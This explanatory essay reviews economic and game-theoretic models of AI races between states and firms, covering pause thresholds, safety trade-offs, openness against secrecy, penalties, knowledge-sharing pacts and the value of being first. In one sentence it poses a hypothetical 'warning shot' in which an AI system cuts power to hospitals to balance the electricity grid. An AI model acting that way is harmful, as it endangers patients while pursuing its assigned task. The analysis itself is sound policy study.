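The thresholds for a pause are surprisingly low. Evenly matched states could maintain one if the disaster were only 1.6 times as bad as winning was good, and if it were more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced. A large lead makes the leading state cautious, since it will probably win anyway, but makes the state behind more reckless.

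The results depend on what pausing means. In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and win it safely, so two equal states that both pause can each expect half the prize. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the less favourable assumption that nobody gains anything if both sides pause. Racing against a state that pauses is then worthwhile until the probability of disaster exceeds

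*W / (W + D)*

where *W* is the value of winning. At a 15% risk, the disaster has to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before a pause becomes stable. At 10% it has to be 9 times as bad, and at 1% it has to be 99 times as bad.

In the earlier example of a disaster that kills 10% of people everywhere, the United States would lose about $480 trillion. If winning the race were worth $160 trillion, or about five years of American output, the loss from the disaster would be three times the gain from winning. That ratio is enough for a stable pause between equals according to Roussel and colleagues, but not according to the forum post, which would require a 25% risk. Extinction would be at least ten times as bad for the United States as that disaster, so a 15% risk of it would make a pause stable by either calculation.

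The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as losing control of AI permanently. Those answers concern AI in general, but the model's figure should cover only the risk added by racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller. Lowering the figure to 5% would raise the threshold for a stable pause between equals only from 1.6 to 2.9, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. In the forum post's calculation, where speed and risk are separate, the same change would raise the threshold from 5.7 to 19.

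Policy depends on how bad governments think the disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that followed. But signing a declaration doesn't require much of a government, and the American institute's budget suggests that concern has so far had little influence on what the US government will fund.

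### When restraint can be answered with restraint

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model AI development as a gradual process in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold, but once it goes above, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

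Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same at every distance above the safety threshold. Two firms that race then increase their profits about 5 percentage points a year faster than two firms that keep pace with safety. If the risk is below 5% a year, this gain outweighs it and both firms race. A firm that slows down alone gives up about 10 points of growth a year, so permanent racing can remain an equilibrium until the risk reaches 10%. Above that, at least one firm could do better by changing its behaviour. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.

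In Tan's model, the size of the risk matters because the leading firm can reduce it. The danger comes from the most capable system, so if the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the follower catches up. The follower can't reduce the risk by slowing down. But even a high risk doesn't guarantee that the leader will slow down. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

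Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can develop systems internally for a while before its rival finds out can build a lead that the rival's response won't erase. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough, but at high levels they can do so however long it is.

Trust also matters. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, they eventually stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither may ever stop, which would make disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that would never stop. Better monitoring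 usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. They also note that firms would slow down more readily if they took losses to society into account. A government that counted its citizens' deaths as a loss would also slow down more readily, so this model gives some support to government control. That support is weaker if governments hide their work better than firms do, or trust each other less.

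### What a state can achieve by waiting

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying as soon as the other state decides to wait. In his model, longer safety research makes AGI safer, according to the formula *π = 1 − e^(−λτ)*, where *τ* is the length of the research and *λ* is how quickly it improves safety. If *λ* is 0.2 a year, eight years of research make AGI about 80% safe, and another year and a half makes it 85% safe. But a state compares leading and following at the same date, so waiting adds no research time.

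Suppose instead that the rival needs another year and a half and spends it on safety research. The state that waits still loses the prize, but the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 15%. Even this modest delay makes the size of the disaster matter to the decision again. The going-first threshold rises from $12.5 trillion to $25 trillion if the disaster would cost $200 trillion, and to $137.5 trillion if it would cost $2,000 trillion.

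Tan accepts that a state with a safe lead would behave differently. If inspectors could confirm that its rival was far from deploying AGI, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until deployment was worthwhile regardless of the race. He expects this restraint to end when the rival gets close, because inspections would also show a state when it was about to lose, and that state might then rush out an unsafe system.

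A state's incentive to go first also depends on whether a second dangerous project adds to the risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) considers two parties that each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. If the risks from the two projects add up, the decision is a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that finds its own project worth the added risk will go ahead whatever the other does. If they don't add up, a second project brings no new danger once the first is under way, and the parties are in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both prefer joint restraint but neither wants to be restrained alone. The risk of AI systems escaping human control may be partly of each kind. One uncontrollable superintelligence might be as bad as two, but two projects with moderately unreliable systems have more chances for something to go wrong than one.

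For states, the pessimistic model fits best near the end of a close race, when neither side can see what the other is doing and the first deployment would decide the outcome. It fits less well in a long competition with many releases, because each government can watch how the other responds to a delay, and a leader several months ahead can spend several weeks on a test without losing its lead. But a government that believes the race is nearly over and its rival cannot be stopped will act as the model predicts, even if those beliefs are wrong.

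A serious but limited accident would help test the models. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot", for example an AI system cutting power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, would do little to slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. Otherwise, it would only raise their estimate of *D*, which cancels out, and would make states hurry more if they thought themselves safer than their rivals. In the RAND model, the same accident could raise *c* enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If two rival governments slowed down together after an accident, without any new treaty or penalty, that would be evidence against the cancellation effect.

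Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. His model predicts this, but governments that didn't believe the warnings would also have sped up.

### Making the leader pay, or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower doesn't pay, so that it no longer cancels out. If the penalty is *P* and the leader pays it whenever its system turns out to be unsafe, the going-first threshold in a winner-take-all race becomes

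*(I + (1 − π)P) / π*

This equals the planner's threshold when *P* is *2D*, because the leader then faces a penalty as large as the harm to both states. In the example with the smaller disaster, a penalty of $400 trillion would raise the threshold from $12.5 trillion to $112.5 trillion. Tan acknowledges that no firm or state could pay so much, but smaller penalties would also help, and one of $50 trillion would double the threshold to $25 trillion.

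Since nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe, the leader would have to deposit it beforehand. It would lose the deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than the formula, in which the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. A leader certain to lose its deposit would need to deposit only $80 trillion to face the same threshold of $112.5 trillion.

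The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share its gains from AGI. The going-first threshold reaches the planner's when the follower's share is

*(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)*

For the smaller disaster, the suicide region disappears when the follower gets 44% of the prize, and all three thresholds meet at $112.5 trillion. For the larger disaster, the follower would have to get 49%, an almost equal split. A smaller share would still slow the two states somewhat. If the follower got a quarter, the going-first threshold would double to $25 trillion.

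A government could impose both remedies on firms in its own country. It could require a deposit before a firm deployed a system, keep the money if the firm broke the rules, and tax the winner to compensate the others. Firms might not be able to afford a large enough deposit, but they do have an authority above them that could demand one.

States have no such authority. Two governments could agree to leave deposits with a third country, but either could refuse to pay in or withdraw from the agreement before deploying. Tan warns that a leader might willingly give up its deposit in exchange for total dominance. Promises to share the prize are also weak, because a state that had just gained a decisive advantage could break its promise. A rival that foresaw this would act as if its share were zero. Sharing is more credible if it happens before the race is over, for instance through a joint project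 or access to each other's systems, because each side can still withdraw if the other cheats.

A government that takes control of AI development can no longer apply these remedies, because it has become one of the competitors and cannot act as an outside authority that holds the leader's deposit.

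## How the number of rivals, hostility and the size of the lead affect safety

A state in Tan's model chooses whether to deploy first, but not how safe its system will be on that date. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor chooses its own safety level, but more safety slows it down. The danger in this model depends on the number of competitors, how hostile they are and how far ahead the leader is.

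### Choosing how much safety to give up

There are *n* competitors, which could be firms or states. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between competitors. A competitor doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

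The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a competitor's score. This is enough for the least capable competitor to match the most capable one if *μ* is 1, but it rarely changes who wins if *μ* is 10.

Suppose first that nobody knows any capability, even its own. All competitors then choose the same safety level, and each has a *1/n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, there are two effects:

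- Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *(1 − e)s*, so it gains *ε × es/μ*.
- If it wins anyway, its system is less safe. This costs it *ε/n*.

In equilibrium, where no competitor can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the loss. The safety level and the risk of disaster are then

*s = μ/(en)* and *1 − s = 1 − μ/(en)*

If *μ* is at least *en*, every state chooses full safety. For two states with *μ* = 1, the risk is 50% when *e* is 1 and zero when *e* is 0.5.

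In the model, a planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would always choose full safety, because somebody will win in any case and delay does no harm. All the risk therefore comes from rivalry, and a state with no rival would take none.

The calculation changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. If the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second competitor can overtake it only by setting its own safety at least *Δ* lower. It would then get *s − Δ* at best, compared with *(1 − e)s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is

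*s = Δ/e*

The leader chooses this level, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 builds a system with a 20% chance of being safe, because taking more care would give its rival an incentive to overtake it. Two states with *μ* = 1 are a third of a point apart on average, so the average risk of an unsafe system is 67%. Halving *e* to 0.5 lowers that risk to about 42%.

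Armstrong and colleagues also consider competitors that know only their own capability. Weak competitors then cut corners, while strong ones can be careful. The table uses their formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Competitors | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
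| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous in every column. The risk falls instead when capability matters a lot and each competitor knows only its own capability, because the most capable of five competitors is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two competitors and 0.5% with five.

### Hostility is relative to the disaster

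In this model, enmity (*e*) is the amount a state loses when its rival wins instead of it, divided by the amount it loses when a disaster happens instead of its own victory. A worse disaster therefore lowers *e*, even if the two states hate each other as much as before.

In the earlier example, winning was worth $160 trillion to the United States, and a disaster that killed 10% of people everywhere would cost it $480 trillion. If China's victory were worth nothing to the United States, *e* would be 160/640, or 0.25. With two such states, *μ* = 1 and known capabilities, the risk of disaster would be 23%. If China's victory would instead cost the United States $160 trillion, *e* would be 0.5 and the risk 42%.

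If the disaster is ten times as bad and China's victory is again worth nothing, enmity falls to about 0.03 and the risk to about 3%. The extra caution doesn't fully make up for the larger disaster, so the average loss from disaster still rises from about $110 trillion to $153 trillion for each state. Tan's states don't respond to a larger disaster with more caution, because they can't make their own systems safer by going more slowly.

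An enmity of 1 is probably too high for most pairs of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It adds that this preference could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the race that followed would be less bad. Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but the competitors in their model are already racing and have no agreement to break.

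They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A merger also reduces the number of competitors. However, merging two American laboratories would not reduce the enmity between the United States and China, or the number of competitors if those two countries are the ones that matter.

### Whether states should know how far ahead their rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to this condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Governments now know much more, because they can test the systems that foreign companies release. In practice, the choice is between secrecy, where each state knows mainly its own capability, and openness.

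Openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. With two states, enmity *e* = 1 and importance of capability *μ* = 3, the risk is 15% if each state knows only its own capability and 30% if both capabilities are known. Under secrecy, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both states to be weak, whereas under openness the winner is dangerous whenever the two are close in capability.

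This result assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* wins with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))*

The parameter *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

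Luck generally makes the race safer because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances of winning. Under openness, two states that learn they are far apart can both relax. Two that learn they are close have a reason to cut corners, but a weak one if the outcome is largely luck. Luck has less effect under secrecy, since a weak state still suspects that it is behind. In a simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it, where luck matters only a little. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with either openness or secrecy.

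Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should reveal their capabilities early in a race, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so a state could not count on extra effort to give it much advantage. A government would find this advice hard to follow with AI, because it would have to know that the end was near and could not take back what it had already revealed.

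The historical examples support the idea loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this claim, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race.

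These cases show that governments react to what they believe about their rivals. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the missile race was mostly about having more missiles and a failed satellite launch did not endanger the whole world. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose one case to illustrate each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases don't test whether the pattern holds in general.

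Openness can also let a state reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one, but neither model includes this because each state chooses only once. In the repeated games described earlier, restraint is possible because each side can see what the other does. A government deciding whether to accept inspections would have to weigh this benefit as well as the effect the models describe. The case for inspections is stronger if they come with an agreement about what each side will do when it sees the other slow down.

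### When the loser can cause the disaster too

The results so far assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A losing state may still run dangerous tests during the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. When the loser's safety counts, each state gets less protection from its own caution and has more reason to leave caution to its rival. If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, luck plays no part, and *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. With *e* = 0.5, it rises from zero to 25%.

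Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than emissions of nitrogen oxides since 1985, and they attribute the difference to how much of the benefit of a cut stays with the country that makes it. This is an ordinary externality, and it adds to the effect of the race. It matters for AI if the danger comes from experiments inside many laboratories as well as from the first system to cross some threshold.

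They also consider the type of government, and expect democracies to mind a disaster more than autocracies do because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. On that assumption, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. A government's caution therefore depends partly on its opponent. But the model provides no evidence that democracies are more careful with technology, and avoiding publicized battlefield deaths is different from making sacrifices to prevent an accident that may never happen.

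### The capable laggard

In the models above, close races are dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion for some races. In its model, states learn more about a technology over time and can wait until they understand its risks. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard gambles on a risky version while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

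The models differ because they treat capability differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability makes a state faster but no safer, so two equal states can only compete by taking more risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that catches up has also learned how the technology works, and can get the same performance with less danger. The first model would better fit a laggard that caught up in AI by buying more computing power, while the second would better fit one that learned how to test and control its systems.

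It is hard to say whether a government should try to widen its lead, because a longer lead allows the leader to be more careful but may also push a capable rival into gambling, unless the rival falls so far behind that it gives up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large gap can similarly lead the state in front to pause while the one behind races.

In an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after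 which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Analysing the data afterwards, they found that players whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had nearly twice the odds of choosing it too.

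The effect of falling behind is less clear than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The setback also hurt only the player who risked it, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that both sides share. It supports the idea that recklessness is contagious better than the idea that laggards start it.

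### When safety research makes the race more dangerous

Making a technology safer can lead people to use it more recklessly, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety research when states are not yet using the most dangerous versions of a technology.

For example, say a state can deploy either a cautious version of a system or a powerful one, and it considers losing to its rival 60% as bad as a disaster.

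| Version | Chance of disaster | Chance of losing | Average cost, in disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 49% | 0.304 |
| Powerful, before research | 20% | 20% | 0.320 |
| Powerful, after research | 12% | 20% | 0.240 |

Before the research, the state prefers the cautious version. Researchers then make the powerful version safer, the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 12%. The state considers itself better off because it is now much less likely to lose, but everyone who has no stake in the contest is worse off. Only research that brought the powerful version's risk below 1% would make them safer than before.

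The effect of safety research depends on what states would have done without it. If the same state thought losing was 90% as bad as a disaster, it would prefer the powerful version even without the research, so the research would lower the risk from 20% to 12%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a bitter race, where states are already taking the worst risks, than in one where fear of an accident still holds them back.

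Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety gives firms less reason to race, because those that keep pace with safety can develop more quickly. Even when progress is very fast, firms may still race if each expects the other to. These findings are compatible. A small improvement may do harm if it makes a dangerous system look acceptable, while steady progress that lets everyone advance safely should do good. To avoid that harm, researchers could concentrate on making less dangerous systems more useful, so that states have a better alternative.

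### Paying the laggard in knowledge

A leader might persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing knowledge with it, as Stafford and Trager (2022) propose in *The IAEA Solution*. They base this on the bargain in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to provide.

In one model, two states do AI research that brings ordinary benefits but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The research may also at any point produce a "transformative" AI that ends the race. Under a pact between the states, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, both return to racing permanently.

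The leader is guaranteed to be first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it. Accidents are also less common, because only one state does research and the other receives only technology the leader has already tried.

Paying the laggard not to race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. A leader that paid every year would have no reason to continue once it was too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

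Whether the pact holds depends on how much ordinary AI research is worth and how far apart the states are:

- If ordinary research is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up by itself, and no pact is necessary.
- If it is worth more, the laggard would keep doing research however far behind it was. A pact can then prevent the race, but often only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to overtake, and a leader with a very long lead would rather keep its discoveries.
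- If it is worth too much, no gap makes the pact acceptable to both.

The upper limit may not hold when accidents are harmful enough, because the leader may then share with even a distant laggard to keep it from causing one. High stakes can also help, because a leader with more to lose has more reason to offer concessions to a rival that might otherwise catch up.

In one worked case, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard breaks it when it is one discovery behind, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three. Other values allow a wider range of gaps, but governments that disagree about who is ahead and by how much would find such a sensitive bargain difficult. Stafford and Trager show that the pact can survive some cheating that neither side can see. Their model leaves out a harder problem, which is that governments would need enough control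 over their own companies to make one side share and the other stop.

### More competitors, or more resources for each

Newer work separates the effect of the number of competitors from the effect of how much money and computing power they have. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which agrees with the older model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on the size of the market. In a small market, where firms expect to gain from AGI on average, they also have more to spend on safety. In a market so large that firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI, the extra resources make a disaster more likely.

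If this applies to states, limiting computing power in a race between two of them could leave both with fewer resources for safety. The limits would still give them more time, and a government can't use the model to determine which of these effects is larger in practice.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the same research, reports two more hopeful results. If one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have the same effect on private firms. The second result depends on the government project being cautious. A project built to keep up with a foreign rival might favor speed and become another competitor.

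Some formal work on states assumes its conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". If safety slows the growth of capability, a state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both states choose less safety than would be best for the world. But this measure of security leaves out the harm a disaster would do. A state that cared only about this measure would neglect safety even without a rival, so the formula can't show that rivalry causes the neglect.

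*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. This is more useful than a single figure for "racing pressure", which could hide opposing changes. For example, a government that took over from a firm might count more of the harm to others but also face a fiercer contest.

### What the models take for granted

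The percentages in these models are not forecasts, because the models' assumptions do not come from measurements of AI development. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. Some precautions, such as a long test before release, clearly take time. Others, such as making a weapon follow orders reliably, may make a system more useful, and competitors would adopt those even in a bitter race. If the first precautions slow development only a little and only the last ones slow it a lot, competitors will also be much less reckless than a fixed trade-off implies.

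Each state in these models acts like a single person who calculates well. Real governments contain armed services, intelligence agencies and politicians who disagree about the risk, and the companies that know most about the risk may have reasons to play it down. The players in the experiment were single people with clear instructions, and they still chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Governments may do better because they have experts and more time. Even so, the models probably predict whether a small change in enmity or risk raises or lowers safety better than they predict by how much.

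Most of these models also have a single finishing line, and whoever crosses it first gets the prize, so even a tiny lead at the end matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh instead let profits rise and fall with each firm's capability, and their firms can sometimes restrain themselves. If AI keeps improving through many releases and the second state can soon copy the first, losing one round does little harm, enmity is low, and states have less reason to cut corners. But if the first state to reach some level of AI can stop all others from following, there is a real finishing line, and even states that dread a disaster may give up a good deal of safety to cross it first.

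## What states expect to gain from being first

A state might hope that being first in AI will let it overpower its rivals militarily, or grow rich by selling AI and using it throughout its economy. The military aim justifies more risk, because a state that loses a military contest may lose its independence, while one that comes second in an industry can usually buy what the winner makes.

### A decisive military advantage

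The largest military prize is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find four assumptions behind the view that a state should race for this prize: someone could build AGI soon, controlling it while rivals do not would give a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets this advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will.

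Whether AGI would give a decisive advantage is much disputed. The leader would have to stay ahead long enough to use its AI, turn it into military force, and overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

### How long a lead lasts

American models have been ahead of Chinese ones for years, but not by much. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In the summer of 2026, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months and Sasha Baker of OpenAI put it at about six, both in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

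Both companies compete with Chinese developers, but an independent comparison supports what they say. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model.

Other measures make the gap look very small or very large. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. But when the British and American governments tested hacking ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Percentages are also a poor measure of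 how far behind a model is in time. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored only 6% less than the best American models but was more than half a year behind them.

Whether a six-month lead gives a state a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that such an advantage may require being many steps ahead, for example at capability level 30 when the rival is at level 15. A lead that stayed at six months would equal six levels if AI improved by one level a month, and 15 levels if it improved by two and a half levels a month. Faster progress is plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

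But the rival may not stay six months behind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that progress by the leader often helps the follower catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

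Followers also learn by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without distillation. Spies could erase even a lead that long by stealing a finished model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the most capable state attackers.

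Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on chips to themselves for decades. Both require manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. The most advanced AI depends on such chips, and according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder, the Chinese company Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra says, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Brookings describes how Chinese companies have coped by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and by making their models more efficient. So far, the United States has only a modest lead in models despite its enormous lead in chips.

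A lead might also last if AI became good enough to improve itself, because the first state to reach that point could pull away. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader while the follower starts its own cycle of improvement. They wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and that acceleration makes diminishing returns a less safe assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a state that pulled away would gain nothing if it lost control of the system, and that rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely.

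### From better software to usable force

A state can turn better AI into a weapon almost immediately if the weapon is software. This is why Chhabra thinks even six to nine months of superior hacking ability matters for national security.

Drones take longer because they have to be manufactured. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories, energy or trained military units that a drone fleet needs. Suppose AGI could design a far better drone in a day, but building a large fleet took three years. A rival six months behind in AI would finish its own fleet six months after the leader, or sooner if it had more factories. China might well have more factories, and Chhabra estimates that it is adding seven to eight times as much energy as the United States.

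Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and thought AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

### Overcoming nuclear weapons

A state with overwhelming conventional forces still could not dominate a rival that was able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads and the attacker wants a 90% chance that none of them gets through. If the attacker's chance of stopping each warhead is *p*, and the outcomes are independent, it needs

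*p^500 = 0.9*

so *p* has to be 99.98%. If *p* were 99%, five warheads would get through on average. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a single major city.

The outcomes would not be independent if AI could disable every weapon at once, for instance by attacking the rival's command system. Writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could do this reliably. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks, or deliver its weapons another way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident, because AI might make missiles and submarines much easier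 to find.

Nuclear deterrence is probably the best reason to doubt that the first state to build AGI would dominate the world. A smaller advantage could still be valuable, for example in a conflict that both sides kept non-nuclear.

### The economic prize

A country can benefit from the best AI without building it. Its companies can pay for access to a foreign model or download an open one, and its engineers can learn from what others have done. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between AI models, and that a product doesn't become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. In Tan's model, this would make *S*, the share of the prize left to the second state, much larger for the economic prize than for the military one.

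The leader might keep more of the gains if scale matters. Serving millions of customers takes a lot of chips, and Chhabra says Chinese developers were already having trouble meeting demand for their newest models in the summer of 2026. A company that can serve more customers also earns more to spend on chips. Baker thinks even companies that give their models away can keep customers by selling them related services.

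Standards could have a similar effect. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. A country's companies would benefit if foreign customers adopted rules that suited their products. These are the usual advantages of leading an industry. Losing them could reduce a country's employment and tax revenue, but would be very unlikely to threaten its independence.

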